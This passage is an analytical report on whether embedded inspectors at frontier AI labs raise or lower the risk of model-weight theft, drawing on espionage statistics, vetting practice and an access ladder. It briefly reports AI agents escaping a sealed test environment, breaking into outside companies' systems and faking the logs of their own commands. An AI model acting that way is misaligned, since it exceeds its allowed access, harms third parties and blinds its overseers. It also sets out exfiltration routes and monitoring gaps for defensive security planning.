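# The net effect of embedded inspectors on security at frontier AI labs

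## What embedded inspectors are and what a lab has to protect

An embedded inspector is a government official who works inside a company continuously, with a right to see its records, systems and staff. The United States has posted such officials to nuclear power plants and large banks for decades, and some researchers now want governments to supervise frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, in a similar way. Each inspector would be one more person who could steal the lab's most valuable files or help a foreign intelligence service steal them, but inspectors could also find weaknesses in the lab's security and press the company to fix them. Whether theft becomes more or less likely depends on who the inspectors are, what they can access, and whether the lab acts on what they report.

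### Model weights and the routes by which they could leave

The files that matter most are the model weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until an AI model does its tasks well. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. In its study of weight security, the US research organisation RAND (2024) explained that a thief would want the weights above anything else at the lab because having them removes the need to train a model. Building an equally good model takes training data, algorithms and a great deal of computing power. RAND quoted reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs little by comparison. RAND's estimate was under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The thief would also need the model's architecture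 to run it, but may be able to infer that from the weights.

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of the developer's control, and nobody can undo it. While a model runs only on the lab's own servers, the lab can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, or switch the model off. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it to remove the refusals the developer built in, and can pass it on. The lab may not notice the theft, because the original stays where it was. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cited press reports on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. As far as public accounts show, outsiders to whom the companies had given access leaked both models.

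An attacker has four main ways in:

- **Outside intrusion.** The attacker breaks into the lab's network from a distance. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that stolen login credentials are among the most common starting points, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months.
- **Suppliers.** Labs depend on cloud companies, hardware and software makers, and outside testers. A tester who works remotely may hold credentials for an unreleased model, so that a break-in at the tester's office becomes a way into the lab.
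- **Insiders.** An insider is anyone with authorised access to a lab's systems or premises, whether employee, contractor or inspector. Insiders may act for money or conviction, or under threat, and some are simply careless.
- **AI agents.** Labs now let their own models carry out long tasks on internal systems with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had reached three outside organisations' systems during tests. Those agents attacked other companies, not their developers' weight stores, but an agent that can get out of a sealed environment could in principle carry files with it, or do so for an attacker who has taken control of it.

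These routes combine. A foreign service might recruit an insider merely to learn which server to attack from outside.

Labs also have to protect algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how a model was designed and trained. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes a bulk copy easier to spot or block, and RAND points out that most work with weights does not require the ability to read them all out. But an engineer can memorize an architecture, and many more people need to know it. So an inspector who has no access to the weights can still leave with information that a rival or a foreign government would pay for.

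### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades a lab's defences by the strongest attacker that they are likely to stop. Its scale runs from SL1 to SL5.

| Security level | Attackers that a lab at this level should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or do not single out the lab |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state cyber services |
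| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable state services |

SL3 is the first level on the scale that covers insiders, so a lab below it cannot dependably defend against its own staff, let alone visitors with staff privileges. At the top of the scale, RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take around five years to develop and implement.

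### How inspectors differ from auditors, testers and evaluators

Several kinds of outsider already check AI companies, and news reports tend to confuse them. A visiting auditor comes for a set period, compares the company's practice with a standard, and leaves. A remote tester usually works off site, studying a model's responses through a connection the lab provides. Charnock and colleagues say that most outside evaluation of frontier models has worked this way. Remote testers see very little of the company beyond the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluation company, was seeking embedded work at the time, but the point about timing holds whether or not one trusts Apollo.

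An embedded evaluator works inside the lab on terms similar to an inspector's, but belongs to an independent, non-government body. Evaluators usually seek employee-level access, meaning accounts, devices and information comparable to those of the lab's own risk staff, which need not include the model weights. An evaluator is there under an agreement that the lab can decline to renew, whereas an inspector would have legal authority to request documents. A government can put its officials through security clearance, which a small nonprofit cannot do alone, but foreign intelligence services already try to read government files.

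The idea of a resident official comes from two older industries. US rules give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors an office at the power plant and the same access as regular plant employees. In banking, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners permanently at large banks, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight biggest bank holding companies. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, so supervision can be close and continuous without a desk on site. A known risk of long postings is capture, in which an inspector drifts towards the interests or outlook of the company inspected.

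### Who is inside the labs as of December 2026

The first postings were short. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for an exercise from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. Around the same time, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at first and six in the end.

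The larger promises date from 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged employee-like access in reply. Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first partner (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is an odd choice for an independent check because Anthropic will pay for the work directly and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

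On 15 October six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. This is the closest thing so far to a resident inspectorate at a frontier lab, and Anthropic compared it to resident bank examiners, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* places SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest of three planned tiers, and reports that Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face. METR's long study of Anthropic's research pace, published on 5 November, began before the September pledge. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) called it separate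 from the embedded programme.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is to place six people inside the company for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot on site, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
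- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will embed researchers whose findings go mainly to OpenAI's own staff.

These people may not all count as embedded evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four picks but judged the access "nothing like employee level". That seems right, since these are short pilots in which the company approves whom the assessors may talk to. The critics do not discuss the security benefit of narrow access, which is that it exposes less that could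 be stolen.

The labs and evaluators have published headcounts for the autumn postings that total twelve people, six at each company. The true figure is somewhat higher, because they gave no numbers for Accenture, Transluce, Goodfire or METR's OpenAI team.

None of these people works for a government, and no public account as of December 2026 shows a government employee embedded in a frontier lab in any country. An unannounced posting is possible, but no public policy of the period suggests one. The White House accord that the big developers signed in September is a voluntary, 308-word pact. Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes it as asking labs to set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. The most likely American employer of inspectors would be the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation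 and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about their independence. The centre and its British counterpart have worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) records, but without resident staff. Evidence about government inspectors at AI labs therefore has to come from evaluators, banks and nuclear plants.

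### The dispute in its simplest form

The case for embedding inspectors is that a lab already trusts hundreds of people, so a handful more hardly changes the odds of theft, and that outsiders with deep access can force better security. Charnock and colleagues come close to the first argument when they write that evaluators under strong restrictions could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. They also argue that embedded staff find vulnerabilities before these cause incidents, and they conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. METR (2026) took the same view after its March pilot found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, though METR has an obvious stake in more such work.

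CNA has reported that labs, by contrast, worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals and that published findings could leak trade secrets. Losing algorithmic insights to competitors is a different risk from a foreign intelligence service copying the weights, and companies also have a commercial reason to keep outsiders at a distance. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs questions the benefit of inspectors. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. If he is right, a small team would add some risk and do little to improve security.

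The "hundreds" in the headcount claim is out of date. Leading labs now employ thousands of people, which makes a few inspectors a smaller share of the staff, but far fewer employees can reach the weights. Suppose that a lab has 3,000 employees and that 60 of them can copy the weights (both figures are invented for illustration). Six inspectors would enlarge the staff by 0.2%. If they could copy the weights too, they would enlarge the group with that access by 10%, and RAND advised labs to shrink that group. If they couldn't, the group would stay the same size, though they could still tell an attacker where the defences are weak. RAND's list of urgent measures also includes bringing in skilled outsiders to attack the lab's defences as a real adversary would, so its advice supports letting inspectors test the defences but counts against letting them copy the weights.

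Three quantities make it possible to compare the two effects. The baseline theft risk, B, is the yearly probability that a lab's weights are stolen when no inspectors are present. The added risk, i, is the yearly probability of theft through the inspectors or their records. If inspection removes a share r of the baseline risk, the lab ends up safer, to a close approximation when these probabilities are small, whenever r × B is larger than i. The break-even reduction, r*, is the share at which the gain and the loss cancel out:

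r* = i / B

The headcount claim is, in effect, that i is small. That settles little unless B is also known, because the same six inspectors have to achieve far more at a lab that is already hard to break into than at one with weak security.

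## How likely an added inspector is to become a spy

A short formula makes the headcount argument exact. Let p be one person's chance, in a given year, of stealing the weights or helping somebody else to steal them. If the insiders act independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them does it is

insider risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one person stays honest for the year, and multiplying all n brackets gives the chance that everybody does. Take 300 people with privileged access and give each a p of 1 in 10,000 (both numbers are purely illustrative), then add six inspectors:

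| Who joins the 300 employees | p for each newcomer | Insider risk per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 2.96% | – |
| Six inspectors as reliable as the employees | 1 in 10,000 | 3.01% | 0.06 points |
| Six inspectors ten times as risky | 1 in 1,000 | 3.54% | 0.58 points |

On these numbers, the headcount argument seems sound. Even inspectors ten times as risky as the employees add little more than half a percentage point.

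But the 300 employees have almost no effect on that result, because when the probabilities are this small, six inspectors add roughly six times their own p regardless of staff size. With 60 privileged employees instead of 300, the insider risk starts at 0.60% and the same six reliable inspectors still add 0.06 points, which is a tenth of the original risk instead of a fiftieth. A larger staff makes the inspectors' share of the risk smaller only because the other employees are themselves a risk. In the break-even formula, a larger staff raises B and leaves i unchanged.

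A person's p depends on ability as well as willingness, so an inspector should be compared with employees who have the same access. For METR's six people at Anthropic, those employees are the company's risk assessment teams. An inspector's access can also be reduced without ending the inspection. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes an arrangement that lets auditors run any test on a model but not copy its parameters.

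### Why a spy service's choice matters more than the headcount

A foreign intelligence service chooses whom to approach, whereas the formula gives every insider a separate chance of becoming a spy each year. Suppose the service can make one serious approach a year and picks the person most likely to agree. If that person is one of the 300 employees and has a 2% chance of agreeing, the yearly risk from recruitment is 2%, and the other 299 hardly affect it. Adding six inspectors with a 1% chance each would not change the risk, because the service would still approach the employee. Adding a single inspector with a 5% chance would raise it to 5%. In practice, even inspectors who are less likely to agree than that employee add slightly to the risk, because services misjudge people and can approach several of them.

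The best public data on how often spies are recruited come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre that keeps a database of Americans who spied. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed 209 of them. Among those who began in 1990 or later, 39 volunteered and 27 were recruited, 16 by a foreign intelligence service and 11 by friends or relatives.

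Most known spies volunteered, so the risk from people like them depends roughly on how many people have access and how inclined each one is to spy. The softest-target model fits the 16 people whom an intelligence service recruited. Frontier labs probably attract more deliberate recruitment than the average government office, so the softest target would matter more there than in Herbig's data. This is a guess, but a security team would be unwise to assume otherwise.

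Friends and relatives also make the formula less reliable by influencing each other's choices. Marta Velazquez, whom Cuban intelligence recruited in 1983, befriended and recruited a fellow graduate student, Ana Montes. Montes became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years. Six inspectors who share an office and come from one small organisation don't have independent chances of becoming spies. If one of them starts working for a foreign service, he knows about the other five's debts, marriages and resentments, which could help him recruit them.

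### What known espionage cases imply about p

The PERSEREC counts also allow a rough check on the figure of 1 in 10,000. Of the 67 offenders who began between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information, when they started, or about 1.4 a year. The number of Americans with clearances ranged from roughly 3 million to 5 million over the period. Assuming an average of 3.5 million, about one in 2.5 million cleared people became a known spy each year. The rate was higher in the 1980s, when 50 of about 4 million cleared Americans started spying over the decade, or about one in 800,000 each year.

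At the recent rate, six cleared inspectors would produce one known spy in about 400,000 years. Nobody should believe that number, for several reasons:

- **Some spies never get caught, and others get caught very late.** Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases than the public record holds. Velazquez's name became public 30 years after her recruitment. Kendall Myers, who became an analyst at the State Department, and his wife Gwendolyn also spied for Cuba for about 30 years.
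- **The recent group is incomplete.** Herbig sorts offenders by the year in which they began, so anyone who started in 2010 and was still undetected when the count closed is missing. The same gap weakens one of the study's cheerful findings, that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the early Cold War to 18% after 1990. Some of that fall may be real, but the recent spies with the longest careers are exactly the ones who would not be in the data yet.
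- **Most cleared people are poor targets.** Millions of clearance holders never handle anything that a foreign service would take much trouble over. Someone with a desk inside a frontier lab would be among the most attractive targets in the country.
- **The database covers American citizens, and mostly government secrets.** A foreign national who robs a technology company does not appear in it.

Some features of the data tend to make the count overstate the risk. The authorities caught 19 of the 67 recent offenders before they had passed anything on, in several cases because the supposed foreign buyer was an undercover agent. The count also includes people who leaked to journalists or broke export rules, which has little to do with stealing weights.

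Correcting for all this is guesswork. If only one cleared spy in ten ever comes to light, and only one cleared person in ten knows enough to be worth approaching, the recent rate rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in 25,000 a year. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a cleared inspector is therefore somewhat pessimistic but reasonable. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 is 25 times the adjusted rate. It might be right for an unvetted person with a weakness a recruiter could exploit, at a lab that is a top target of a major intelligence service, but it looks too high for an ordinary cleared official.

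These rates describe people who went through government vetting. Most lab employees have not, and there is no comparable data series for them, so p is less certain for employees than for inspectors.

### An employee and an official who took secrets

An inspector who becomes a spy may resemble the defendants in two recent American prosecutions, an engineer at a technology company and a government economist.

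Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. They later counted more than 1,000 files. He took designs for Google's AI chips and for the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Labs worry about losing this kind of material, which they class as algorithmic insights. The charges did not concern model weights. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

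His reasons seem to have been commercial. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a young Chinese technology company offered him a job as chief technology officer a few months after the uploads began, and that he founded his own company in China in 2023. He didn't tell Google about either. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look like he was at the office.

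In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He was appealing his conviction that month, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

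John Rogers is closer to an inspector, although he never examined a bank. He was a senior adviser at the Federal Reserve Board, which sets US interest rates and supervises banks, and he worked in its international finance division until 2021. The US Department of Justice's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison* gives the government's account. In 2017 Rogers met a Chinese intelligence operative at a conference in China. Over the following years he met her and her associates in Chinese hotel rooms for what they called academic classes, where he passed on Federal Reserve information she had asked for. He removed classification markings from documents before emailing them to his private account. In February 2020 he told Federal Reserve investigators that he had never shared restricted information outside the Board.

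The press release omits Rogers's acquittal on the more serious charge. The jury found him not guilty of conspiring to steal the information for China and convicted him only of making false statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). In July 2026 the judge sentenced him to 38 months, minus the nearly 18 he had already spent in custody.

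Neither man therefore stands convicted of espionage, but their cases still help show what kind of person a lab has to worry about. Both had ordinary, legitimate access, and both relationships grew out of normal professional life, one from a job offer and the other from a conference. Rogers also stayed in his post into the year after he gave investigators that false answer.

### How inspectors compare with the lab's own staff

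A foreign service might be able to buy an inspector for less than a lab researcher, because most federal officials work on a salary scale that stops just short of $200,000 a year and senior researchers at frontier labs can earn many times that. Money is still the most common motive in Herbig's recent group, but it played a part for only 28% of offenders, down from 45% in the 1980s, and 68% received no payment. Ding already had a Google engineer's salary and wanted a company of his own, so high pay would not have stopped him. It might not have stopped Rogers either. He received about $450,000 in 2023 as a part-time professor at a Chinese university, according to prosecutors quoted in The Straits Times' *Ex-Fed adviser gets 3 years in prison in China secrets case*.

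The effect of grievance is harder to judge. Employees can resent a missed promotion or a layoff. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at the defence company Lockheed, disliked his retirement terms in 1989 and left with a cache of classified documents, which he later tried to sell for $100,000. An inspector doesn't depend on the lab for his career, but he may become bitter if the lab or his own agency ignores what he finds. He could then go to a journalist instead of a foreign embassy. Of the 77 attempts or deliveries that Herbig counts for the recent group, seven were disclosures to the American public. A press leak could embarrass the lab and expose algorithmic insights, but it probably wouldn't include several terabytes of weights.

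Inspectors are less exposed than lab staff to pressure through foreign ties, because the US government gives clearances almost exclusively to citizens, while labs recruit from all over the world. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that an extremely high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that some of them may be impossible to replace. She described her numbers as informal. Employees with parents or siblings in an authoritarian country can, through no fault of their own, face threats that few civil servants face.

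Still, citizenship is a crude filter. The 2008 edition of the PERSEREC study found that 65% of American spies were native born, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy. A citizenship rule would have excluded Ding, a Chinese national with permanent US residence, but not Rogers.

The last difference is that a lab employee can resign and immediately join a competitor, because California, where the largest American labs are based, voids most noncompete agreements. That supports what Charnock and colleagues say about trade secrets, but it has little bearing on whether a foreign intelligence service gets the weights.

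A cleared government inspector probably has a lower p than the average lab employee with the same permissions, mostly because of vetting. An evaluator from a small nonprofit, who has passed only the checks that a company can run, is probably about as risky as the employees he works alongside. That difference matters more than the total number of people in the building.

### What vetting covers and what it misses

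An applicant for a US clearance fills in a questionnaire about their addresses, jobs, relatives abroad, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests over the past seven to ten years. Investigators check the answers against records and, for higher clearance levels, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then judge the file against 13 published guidelines, which cover concerns such as foreign influence, financial trouble and past handling of protected information. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph. Automated checks of criminal and financial records continue after the person is cleared.

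A Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2024. Officials can grant an interim clearance within weeks, but only after much less checking. Thiergart, who co-leads a group working out how labs could reach the top of RAND's security scale, considers US clearance procedures too slow to work for the AI industry. Her objection applies most strongly to clearing a lab's whole technical staff, many of whom would not qualify anyway, and much less to clearing six inspectors, especially if the agency hires people who are already cleared. Still, an average Top Secret application filed on the first day of Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI would not come through until after the pilot ended. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021) argues that the benefits of any measure against espionage should exceed its costs. One drawback of slow vetting is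 that the lab's weaknesses go unreported while an inspector waits for clearance.

People can also change after they pass vetting. Half of Herbig's recent offenders were 40 or older when they began. Benjamin Bishop was 59, a retired army officer who worked as a contractor at the US Pacific Command and held one of the highest clearances. In 2011 he started a relationship with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student, and he later gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defences. The rules required him to report her as a foreign contact, and he filled in the form but altered her name to look like a man's.

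An applicant who already works for the other side is a worse case for any vetting system. Cuban intelligence recruited Velazquez while she was a graduate student, years before her first government job. Its officers told Kendall Myers to look for a job with classified access, and it trained Velazquez and Montes to pass polygraphs. A new inspectorate that has to hire AI specialists quickly would be a good place to send such an applicant. He would have a clean record and would be applying for the access his handlers want.

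Contacts that lead to spying can look respectable. On a disclosure form, a conference in China followed by some teaching looks like normal work for an international economist or an AI researcher. A reviewer who treated every foreign co-author as a warning sign would disqualify nearly all inspectors.

Vetting still helps. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, which led to an investigation, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. He had spied for more than two years, but Kendall Myers spied for about 30. Vetting lowers p at the start and shortens the time a spy can operate. The repeated checks seem to deserve at least as much effort as the first one.

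### When the inspector's own government does the spying

Vetting tests whether a person is loyal to the government that employs him, so it offers no protection if that government wants to use him as a spy.

An arms inspectorate has been used for spying before. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and supplied it with intelligence. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence services had used the inspection teams as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications for purposes beyond the search for weapons. US officials confirmed parts of the story, and Scott Ritter, a former senior inspector, gave a similar account. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied having helped any country to spy.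 Iraq had complained of spies among the inspectors for years, often as an excuse for obstructing them, and the complaint was partly true. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body that employed its inspectors directly.

The headcount formula fails in a case like this because the six inspectors' chances of becoming spies are not independent. One decision in a ministry turns all six at once, and each may believe that he is doing his duty.

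The precedent applies almost directly to an official from another country inside an American lab, or to an international inspectorate under some future treaty. It applies less well to an American official in an American lab, because the US government has legal ways to demand things from a domestic company and less reason to steal from a firm it wants to succeed. If American officials did copy the weights without the company's consent, that would still be weight theft as defined here, and it would create a second copy for foreign intelligence services to target.

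Two measures could partly reduce the risk that an inspector becomes a spy. Charnock and colleagues point out that states must approve each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes to send, partly so that they can protect industrial secrets. A lab could have a similar right to object to a named person, but it might use that right to keep out the most persistent inspectors. A government could also refuse to post anyone who is on loan from an intelligence agency or expects to return to one. But those agencies employ many of the people who already hold clearances and know how state hackers work, so the rule would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

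### Rotation, shared inspectors and cooling-off

Agencies rotate inspectors to limit regulatory capture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, lets a resident inspector stay at one plant for at most seven years. Each rotation gives another person access to sensitive information. Filling six posts for ten years takes 12 people with five-year terms and 60 with one-year terms.

Whether that matters depends on what an inspector takes away with him. Only the six people in post could copy the weights, so for weight theft rotation changes little, provided that the lab really closes the old accounts. Knowledge leaves with the person. If an inspector's knowledge stays useful to a rival or an attacker for L years after he goes, and each posting lasts T years, the number of people who hold current knowledge settles at

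posts × (1 + L / T)

With six posts and knowledge that keeps for two years, five-year terms mean about 8 such people, and one-year terms mean 18.

Some people spy after they have lost their access. Of the 62 offenders in Herbig's study who had no clearance when they began spying, 10 relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see, and two had put documents aside before they lost access. Rogers tried to get Federal Reserve spreadsheets by email in August 2023, about two years after leaving, according to the indictment. From 2006, Russian officers paid for Nicholson's recollections of the mid-1990s, which his son carried out of the prison where Nicholson was serving his sentence. They wanted to know how the Americans had caught him. Details of a lab's defences may also stay valuable for years, whereas most training methods probably go out of date within a couple of years.

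Recruiting a spy often takes time, so one security advantage of short postings is that an inspector who leaves after a year may be gone before the attempt succeeds. Short postings don't help against inspectors who were recruited before they arrived. A term of three to five years seems a reasonable compromise, closer to three for inspectors who see the most, though no study of AI labs has confirmed this.

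Sharing inspectors between labs reduces the number of people who could become spies, but lets each of them expose more labs. Suppose that three labs each need six inspectors, and that p is 1 in 10,000. If eighteen inspectors cover one lab each, the yearly chance that at least one becomes a spy is 0.18%. If six inspectors each cover all three labs, it falls to 0.06%. The expected number of exposed labs is the same in both arrangements, but the worst outcome is larger with shared inspectors, because a single spy could expose all three labs. An inspector with access to three labs is also worth more of a spy service's time, so his p would soon rise above 1 in 10,000.

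An inspector who works at several labs can leak secrets between them without being a spy. If he knows how one lab solved a problem, even a well-meant hint could give the solution away to a competitor. But he can also tell when one lab's security lags behind the others'. Agencies could get much of that benefit by keeping a separate team at each lab and letting a few supervisors compare the teams' reports, with technical details removed. METR already faces this choice, since it has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The safest rule would be that nobody serves at both.

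Cooling-off periods apply after an inspector leaves the job. Charnock and colleagues recommend them to stop knowledge from reaching competitors, and cite as a precedent the one-year bar on senior US bank examiners. That bar is a poor fit because it is meant to prevent capture. It forbids an examiner to take paid work from a bank he has examined, so that he won't go easy on a future employer, but it lets him join a rival bank the week after he resigns. The rule that keeps senior auditors out of top financial jobs at their clients for a year has the same purpose, and it also leaves them free to join a client's competitor.

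To protect algorithmic insights, a rule on inspectors' later employment would have to cover the other labs as well, and probably their suppliers and investors. It would also have to be legally enforceable. California's hostility to such clauses may defeat a ban written into an evaluator's employment contract. Congress could impose a ban on government inspectors by statute, which is an advantage of using officials rather than evaluators. But few AI specialists will accept a civil servant's pay if they also have to stay out of their industry for a year or more afterwards.

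No cooling-off rule would stop a former inspector from selling what he remembers to a foreign government. Robert Hoffman, who had worked on submarine surveillance, retired from the US Navy in November 2011. Within about a year, he had written out secrets from memory for undercover FBI agents he thought were working for Russia. He received 30 years in prison.

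## What inspectors can reach and what they could take

What a former inspector could sell to a foreign government depends on what the lab let him see. There is no settled vocabulary yet for describing levels of access. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues pointed out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. They proposed a taxonomy of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. A security inspection looks mainly at the lab's defences, so it needs a different one.

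### A ladder of access

The table arranges access in five steps, each of which adds to the ones above it.

| Access | Security questions an inspector can answer | What could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews in a supervised room | Who is allowed to reach the weights? Which incidents has the lab recorded? Where do staff think the gaps are? | Knowledge of the defences; algorithmic insights that come up in conversation |
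| Queries to internal models | Will an internal agent try to leave its sealed environment, or reveal a password when asked? | Credentials for an unreleased model; its outputs, which a rival could use as training data |
| Read-only logs | Who opened the weight store last month? Do former employees still have working accounts? Did anyone look into the alarms? | A map of what the lab monitors and what it misses; passwords that the logs recorded by mistake |
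| Employee-level accounts | Can an ordinary account reach things it shouldn't? Do the controls work as the documents describe? | Internal code and chat, and with them many more algorithmic insights; an account from which an intruder could go further |
| Systems that hold weights | Would the defences stop someone from copying the weights? | The weights; if the inspector can also change files, the integrity of the model |

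An inspector can learn a good deal from a lab's records and staff. Charnock and colleagues note that the records may show that the lab tested its safeguards only against weak attacks, and that the people who run a system know things nobody has written down. But the lab chooses which records an inspector sees. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. They worked from transcripts that lacked an estimated 10% of the agents' activity. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set only on the last of their three visits.

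An inspector with direct access to logs depends less on what the lab chooses to show, but logs can be wrong too. In the same attack, the agents had learned to fake the record of their own commands, and METR and Redwood found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. A human thief with administrator rights could do something similar. An inspector therefore needs a second source to compare with the logs, such as a separate count of the data that left the network.

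Giving inspectors employee-level accounts increases exposure more than any other step short of giving them access to the weights. Internal chat mixes safety discussions with business plans and personal information, and it is hard to show an inspector only the relevant parts. But these accounts also make inspections much more useful. In its March pilot at Anthropic, METR found a flaw that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An inspector who read only policy documents would probably have missed it.

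METR treats some of what its staff know as more sensitive than their access to models. METR (2026) sorts the data it holds into four classes by sensitivity. The highest class contains facts about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Keys to unreleased models, or to models without their safeguards, are in the second-highest. Weights don't appear in the list.

### Which tests need the weights

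Most security questions concern the controls protecting a model's weights, not the weights themselves. An inspector can find out who is able to copy the weights by reading the list of permissions. To test whether a bulk copy would set off an alarm, the inspector could place a file of random numbers, as large as the real one, in the same store and try to copy it out. Success would expose the vulnerability without giving the inspector anything of value. The test would prove little unless the lab protected the decoy exactly as it protects the real file.

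Even close study of the model itself seldom requires a copy. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each type of access allows. Their no-copying arrangement, which they call de facto white-box access, allows attacks guided by the model's internal calculations, research into how it represents information, and fine-tuning (training it further). It rules out only one of the listed techniques that work directly on the model, which is copying the parameters.

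The arrangement needs one more safeguard, because the results of an experiment can give away the weights. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of input numbers x by a table of weights W:

y = W × x

Anyone who can choose x and read y exactly can work out W. If x has d entries and W has n rows, d suitable inputs are enough, but they produce n × d output numbers, as many as W contains. The thief has to take out roughly as much data as he would by copying the layer, so a limit on the volume of results also blocks this method.

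A few tests do need deep access:

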